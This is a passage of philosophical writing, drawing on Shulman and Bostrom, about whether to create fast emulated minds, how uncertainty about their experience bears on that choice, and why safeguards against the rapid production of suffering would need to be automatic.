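Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat those that already exist. On some moral views, creating happy new lives is very important, while on others we have no duty to create anybody, however happy they would be. Some philosophers hold the asymmetric view that we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones.

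Uncertainty about how much experience a fast mind would have gives someone creating minds a reason to choose slower ones. A thousand emulations at human speed need about as much computing power as one at k = 1,000. With ordinary robot bodies in the ordinary world, they would together have a thousand hours of experience per clock hour on every view in the table except the one that requires a living body. The fast mind might have a thousand hours, one hour or none. Someone who accepts the asymmetric view has a further reason not to create a fast mind in a slow world, since its possible misery counts heavily against creating it and its possible happiness counts little in favour.

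An emulated person who already exists and wants to speed up is in a different position. If the strongest enactivist view is right, they would lose one hour of experience for each clock hour they spent sped up in an ordinary world, but their experience would presumably return when they slowed down. If internal time counts, they would gain 999 hours for each clock hour. Taking that risk could be reasonable, provided the extra hours were likely to be good.

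If a fast mind already exists and seems to be suffering, doubts about whether it has experiences do little to weaken the case for helping it. If it runs 1,000 times faster than a human mind, a 30% chance that it feels nothing would reduce the expected suffering in one clock hour from 1,000 hours to 700. Pausing it would take almost no effort, and little would be lost if it turned out to have felt nothing.

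Shulman and Bostrom think that any widely acceptable policy should include measures against the extremely efficient production of suffering, even if humans must give something up. For accelerated minds, such measures would have to be automatic. If a person took ten minutes of ordinary time to notice the problem, about a week would already have passed by the clock of a mind at k = 1,000.
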